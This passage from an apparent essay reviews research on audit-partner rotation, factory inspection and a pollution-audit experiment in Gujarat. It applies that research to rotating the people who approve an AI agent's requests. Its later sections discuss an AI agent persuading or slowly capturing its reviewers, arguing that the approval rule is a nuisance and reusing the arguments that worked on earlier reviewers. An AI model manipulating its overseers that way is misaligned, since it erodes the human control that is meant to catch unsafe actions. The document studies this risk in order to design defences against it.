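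American results fit that pattern. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) uses confidential PCAOB data on clients of the six largest audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data covered 2,385 mandatory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). The paper's measures of audit quality include inspectors' findings, corrections to published accounts, and the size of accounting estimates that managers can manipulate. On average, quality did not fall during a partner's five years, and there was little sign that it rose when a new partner took over. An earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), calculates that the sample was large enough for the tests to detect a yearly change in these accounting estimates as small as 0.07% of a company's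 assets.

One result suggests that new audit partners find errors their predecessors missed. Companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, although new errors were no less common in those years.

Every partner in the data faced a legal limit of five years, so the findings don't show that partners can safely stay indefinitely. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent capture or complacency. Testing this would require data on partners who stayed for ten or fifteen years.

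Audit firms also work hard to make the change smooth, which may explain why it has so little effect. At large clients, the incoming partner often "shadows" the outgoing one before taking over. At smaller clients, the new partner works extra hours in the first year. Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client, but the new partner may also learn to accept things the old one had stopped questioning.

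In a smaller American study, Huan Kuang, Robert Whited and colleagues searched 1.3 million company filings and identified 171 partner changes caused by the five-year rule. CPA Practice Advisor reports that they saw no improvement after these changes, and some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely in the first year or so. They urged caution because such misstatements were rare.

### Replacing the whole firm

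Changing the audit firm also replaces its staff and methods, so it should bring a fresher look but lose more knowledge. Many early studies favoured long relationships between auditors and clients. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta review this research in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, including a 2004 study by Carcello and Nagy in which fraudulent reporting was more likely during an audit firm's first three years with a client.

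Companies with troubled accounts may change auditors more often, which would make short relationships look worse than they are. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, found that long-lasting client-auditor pairs already differed from short-lived ones at the start. When they compared each pair only with itself over time, they found no evidence that audit quality rose or fell. Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, estimate an economic model in which longer tenure makes audits cheaper and better. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how clients and auditors choose each other, so the question isn't settled.

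Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Audit Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, studied how long errors remained in companies' accounts. Errors lasted about 9% less time under newer auditors, and 6% longer under long-serving ones, than under auditors who had served for a medium length of time. CPA Practice Advisor reports that each extra year of an auditor's tenure lengthened an error's duration by about 2%, but only during the first ten years.

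Arthur Andersen's collapse created a natural experiment because its clients had to find new auditors whether or not their accounts were sound. Singer and Zhang found that errors that had begun under Andersen ended sooner than similar errors at companies that kept their auditor. This is some of the best evidence that a new reviewer helps, but the new auditors had an unusual reason to be thorough. Relying on Andersen's approval had become a legal risk, so few of them would have accepted its work without checking it. The study could also cover only errors that somebody eventually found.

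Italy passed a law in 1975 requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, and applied it to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. In the period researchers studied, a firm served three years and could win two renewals, for a maximum of nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. New firms worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year while charging 16% less, and later raised their fees by more than the discount. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta report that 58% of the Italian regulator's suspensions of audit partners concerned a firm's first three years with a client. Most firms stayed for all nine years, so an even spread would have put the figure nearer a third.

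These numbers suggest that new auditors make mistakes because they know too little. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta offer another explanation for why the last years were better. Using accounts from 1985 to 2004, they found that auditors were stricter in their final three-year term than in the first two, when they could still win renewal and had more reason to please the client. But by the final term they had also had at least six years to learn the business, and the study cannot fully separate the two causes. Either way, auditors were strictest when they had known the client longest, which is hard to explain if familiarity is the main danger.

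Evidence from other countries is more limited. South Korean companies manipulated their earnings less after the regulator forced them to change auditors, but the regulator chose companies it already suspected. Spain dropped its rotation rule before the first compulsory change took place.

### Inspectors who return to the same factory

Evidence from factory inspection supports the worry about familiarity more clearly. Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on matters such as safety, wages and child labour. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Teams reported fewer violations if they had been to that supplier before. They also reported fewer if the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, if the auditors had less training or experience,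 or if the whole team was male.

The teams were not assigned at random, so suppliers that kept seeing the same auditors may have differed from the rest. A low count of reported violations can also mean that a factory has few of them. Still, the results on training and experience suggest how to rotate inspectors. A company that replaced a returning expert with an untrained newcomer could lose as many detected violations as it gained. It would do better to move experienced inspectors between sites, where they would keep their general skill and lose only their familiarity with one factory.

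### Familiarity or incentives

Auditors might go easy on a client because they have come to trust it or because it pays them. Rotation deals with the first problem much better than the second, since every successor has the same reason to keep the client happy.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of development evaluations, factories in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year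 auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The trial covered 473 factories, 233 of them in the treatment group.

The old system produced largely false reports. Auditors tended to record emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of the control factories broke the limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories in that group then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

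This is the strongest study in the section because it chose at random which factories got the new system. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, and assigning auditors at random also separated many factories from auditors they knew. The trial therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much of the effect came from changing how auditors were paid. The scale of the false reporting makes incentives the more likely cause, since an auditor who had merely grown too trusting might accept a doubtful reading but would be unlikely to write down figures just under the limit at factory after factory.

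The reviewer's company should look for the same conflict of interest before it sets her term. A product team that wants the agent's work finished might choose her, set her bonus, or ask for a more lenient reviewer if she refuses too often. Each new reviewer would then face the same pressure, and rotation would only hide the cause. As in the Gujarat design, a department with no stake in the agent's speed could assign reviewers at random, pay them the same whatever they decide, and have someone recheck a sample of their decisions.

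Better incentives would not be enough to protect reviewers from a persuasive model, because a reviewer with nothing to gain can still come to believe a bad argument. The evidence on familiarity is more relevant to that problem, but it is weaker and more mixed.

### How long a term should be

An auditor's five years is a poor guide for someone who may question a model dozens of times a week. A better approach is to compare what a company loses by changing reviewers with what it loses by keeping them. Suppose a new reviewer wrongly approves a total of *a* extra unsafe requests while she learns the job. Suppose also that the model's influence gradually increases her wrong approvals, adding *d* to the monthly number with each month she stays. Over a term of *T* months,

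average extra wrong approvals per month = a/T + dT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2a/d). The table uses a = 2 and d = 0.1. Both numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either for overseers of AI.

| Term | From inexperience, per month | From growing influence, per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 6 months | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 12 months | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
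| 24 months | 0.08 | 1.20 | 1.28 |

The best term here is just over six months. If the influence grew four times more slowly, the best term would only double, to about 13 months. A company could estimate both numbers by comparing which seeded test items reviewers miss in their first weeks, once they have settled in, and several months later. It should probably count a term in conversations instead of months, since a reviewer with forty requests a week hears far more of the model's arguments than one with four.

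The formula covers only influence that builds up over time. The models tested by Hackenburg and colleagues moved people about 13 points in a single short conversation. A new reviewer is as exposed to this as the one she replaces, so even very short terms wouldn't prevent it. If all of a model's influence worked this way, *d* would be zero and changing reviewers would only add mistakes. Getting a second opinion is a better response to a single persuasive conversation.

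It is also uncertain how long a reviewer should stay away before she returns. Most of the shift in those experiments had disappeared five to ten months later, which suggests that a break of that length might help. But those participants had only one conversation, while a reviewer may have had a thousand. A break also requires an end to regular contact. In its guidance on partner rotation, *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, the SEC, the American markets regulator, does not count a period toward a partner's break if the partner continues to serve the client during it. By the same standard, a former reviewer who uses the agent every day for her own work is not having a break from it.

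### Exposing more people to the same model

Rotation exposes more people to the model, and some of them may be easy to persuade. Suppose the model could persuade one person in ten almost at once and the others never. If a company keeps one reviewer for three years, there is a 10% chance that the reviewer is easily persuaded. With six-month terms, it needs six reviewers over the same period, and the chance that at least one is easily persuaded rises to 47%.

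The expected time under a captured reviewer is the same in both cases, about three and a half months out of 36. Rotation replaces a small chance of three years under a captured reviewer with a much larger chance of six months under one. This is an improvement if the company can undo the damage when the next reviewer arrives. It may be worse for requests such as deleting the only copy of something, where a single wrong approval does permanent harm. Those requests should need two people's approval however often the reviewers change.

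Rotation also leaves fewer people who haven't heard the agent's arguments. After three years, six people have spent months hearing why the approval rule is a nuisance, and most of them probably still work for the company. If the substitutes and the colleague who reads the log come from the same small team, soon all of them will have heard the arguments. The company could keep a few qualified people away from the agent and use them only for second opinions.

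The agent might also get better at persuading reviewers with practice. If it can read its old conversations, it can find the arguments that worked on earlier reviewers and try them on the next one. The company should therefore keep those conversations out of the agent's memory. It also should not restart a reviewer's term when it replaces the model with a new version, unless tests show that the new version no longer influences her in the same direction.

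### Handing over and rechecking old decisions

European law requires audit firms to rotate their senior staff gradually, person by person, rather than replace a whole team at once. A company with two reviewers on six-month terms could replace one of them every three months, so that someone with experience always remains. Very short terms create another problem, which *Empirical evidence* (Pettinicchio, 2020) raises about rotating both firms and partners. People who expect to leave soon have less reason to learn the client's business. Similarly, a reviewer with only eight weeks to serve may not bother to learn how the backups work.

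The reviewer's successor needs her knowledge but not the opinions she has formed. An outgoing European audit firm must give the new one access to its reports and related information, and American guidance lets an audit team talk to a departed partner, within limits, about past accounting issues. The reviewer could likewise hand over a map of the databases, a list of engineers to call, and an account of past incidents. She should leave out the model's justifications and her own views on which rules are pointless. If her successor has to shadow someone, shadowing the storage engineers would be safer than shadowing her.

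The successor should also recheck some of the old decisions. In the ladder of responses, a review of past approvals follows a failed test, but this one would happen at every handover, so it would not imply wrongdoing. The successor may find old errors, which may be why corrections rose after a change of partner in American audits. The departing reviewer may also take more care in her last months, as Chinese audit partners apparently did, if she knows the check is coming. The company should therefore announce it at the start of her term.

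The successor could first review the permissions still in force, then a random sample of other approvals. For each one, she would see only the request and the facts available at the time, and record her own decision before learning her predecessor's.

When the successor disagrees with her predecessor, either could be wrong, since the successor is new and may refuse requests out of ignorance. An engineer who doesn't use the model should settle each dispute from the records. If the engineer mostly sides with the predecessor, the successor needs more training before she approves requests alone.
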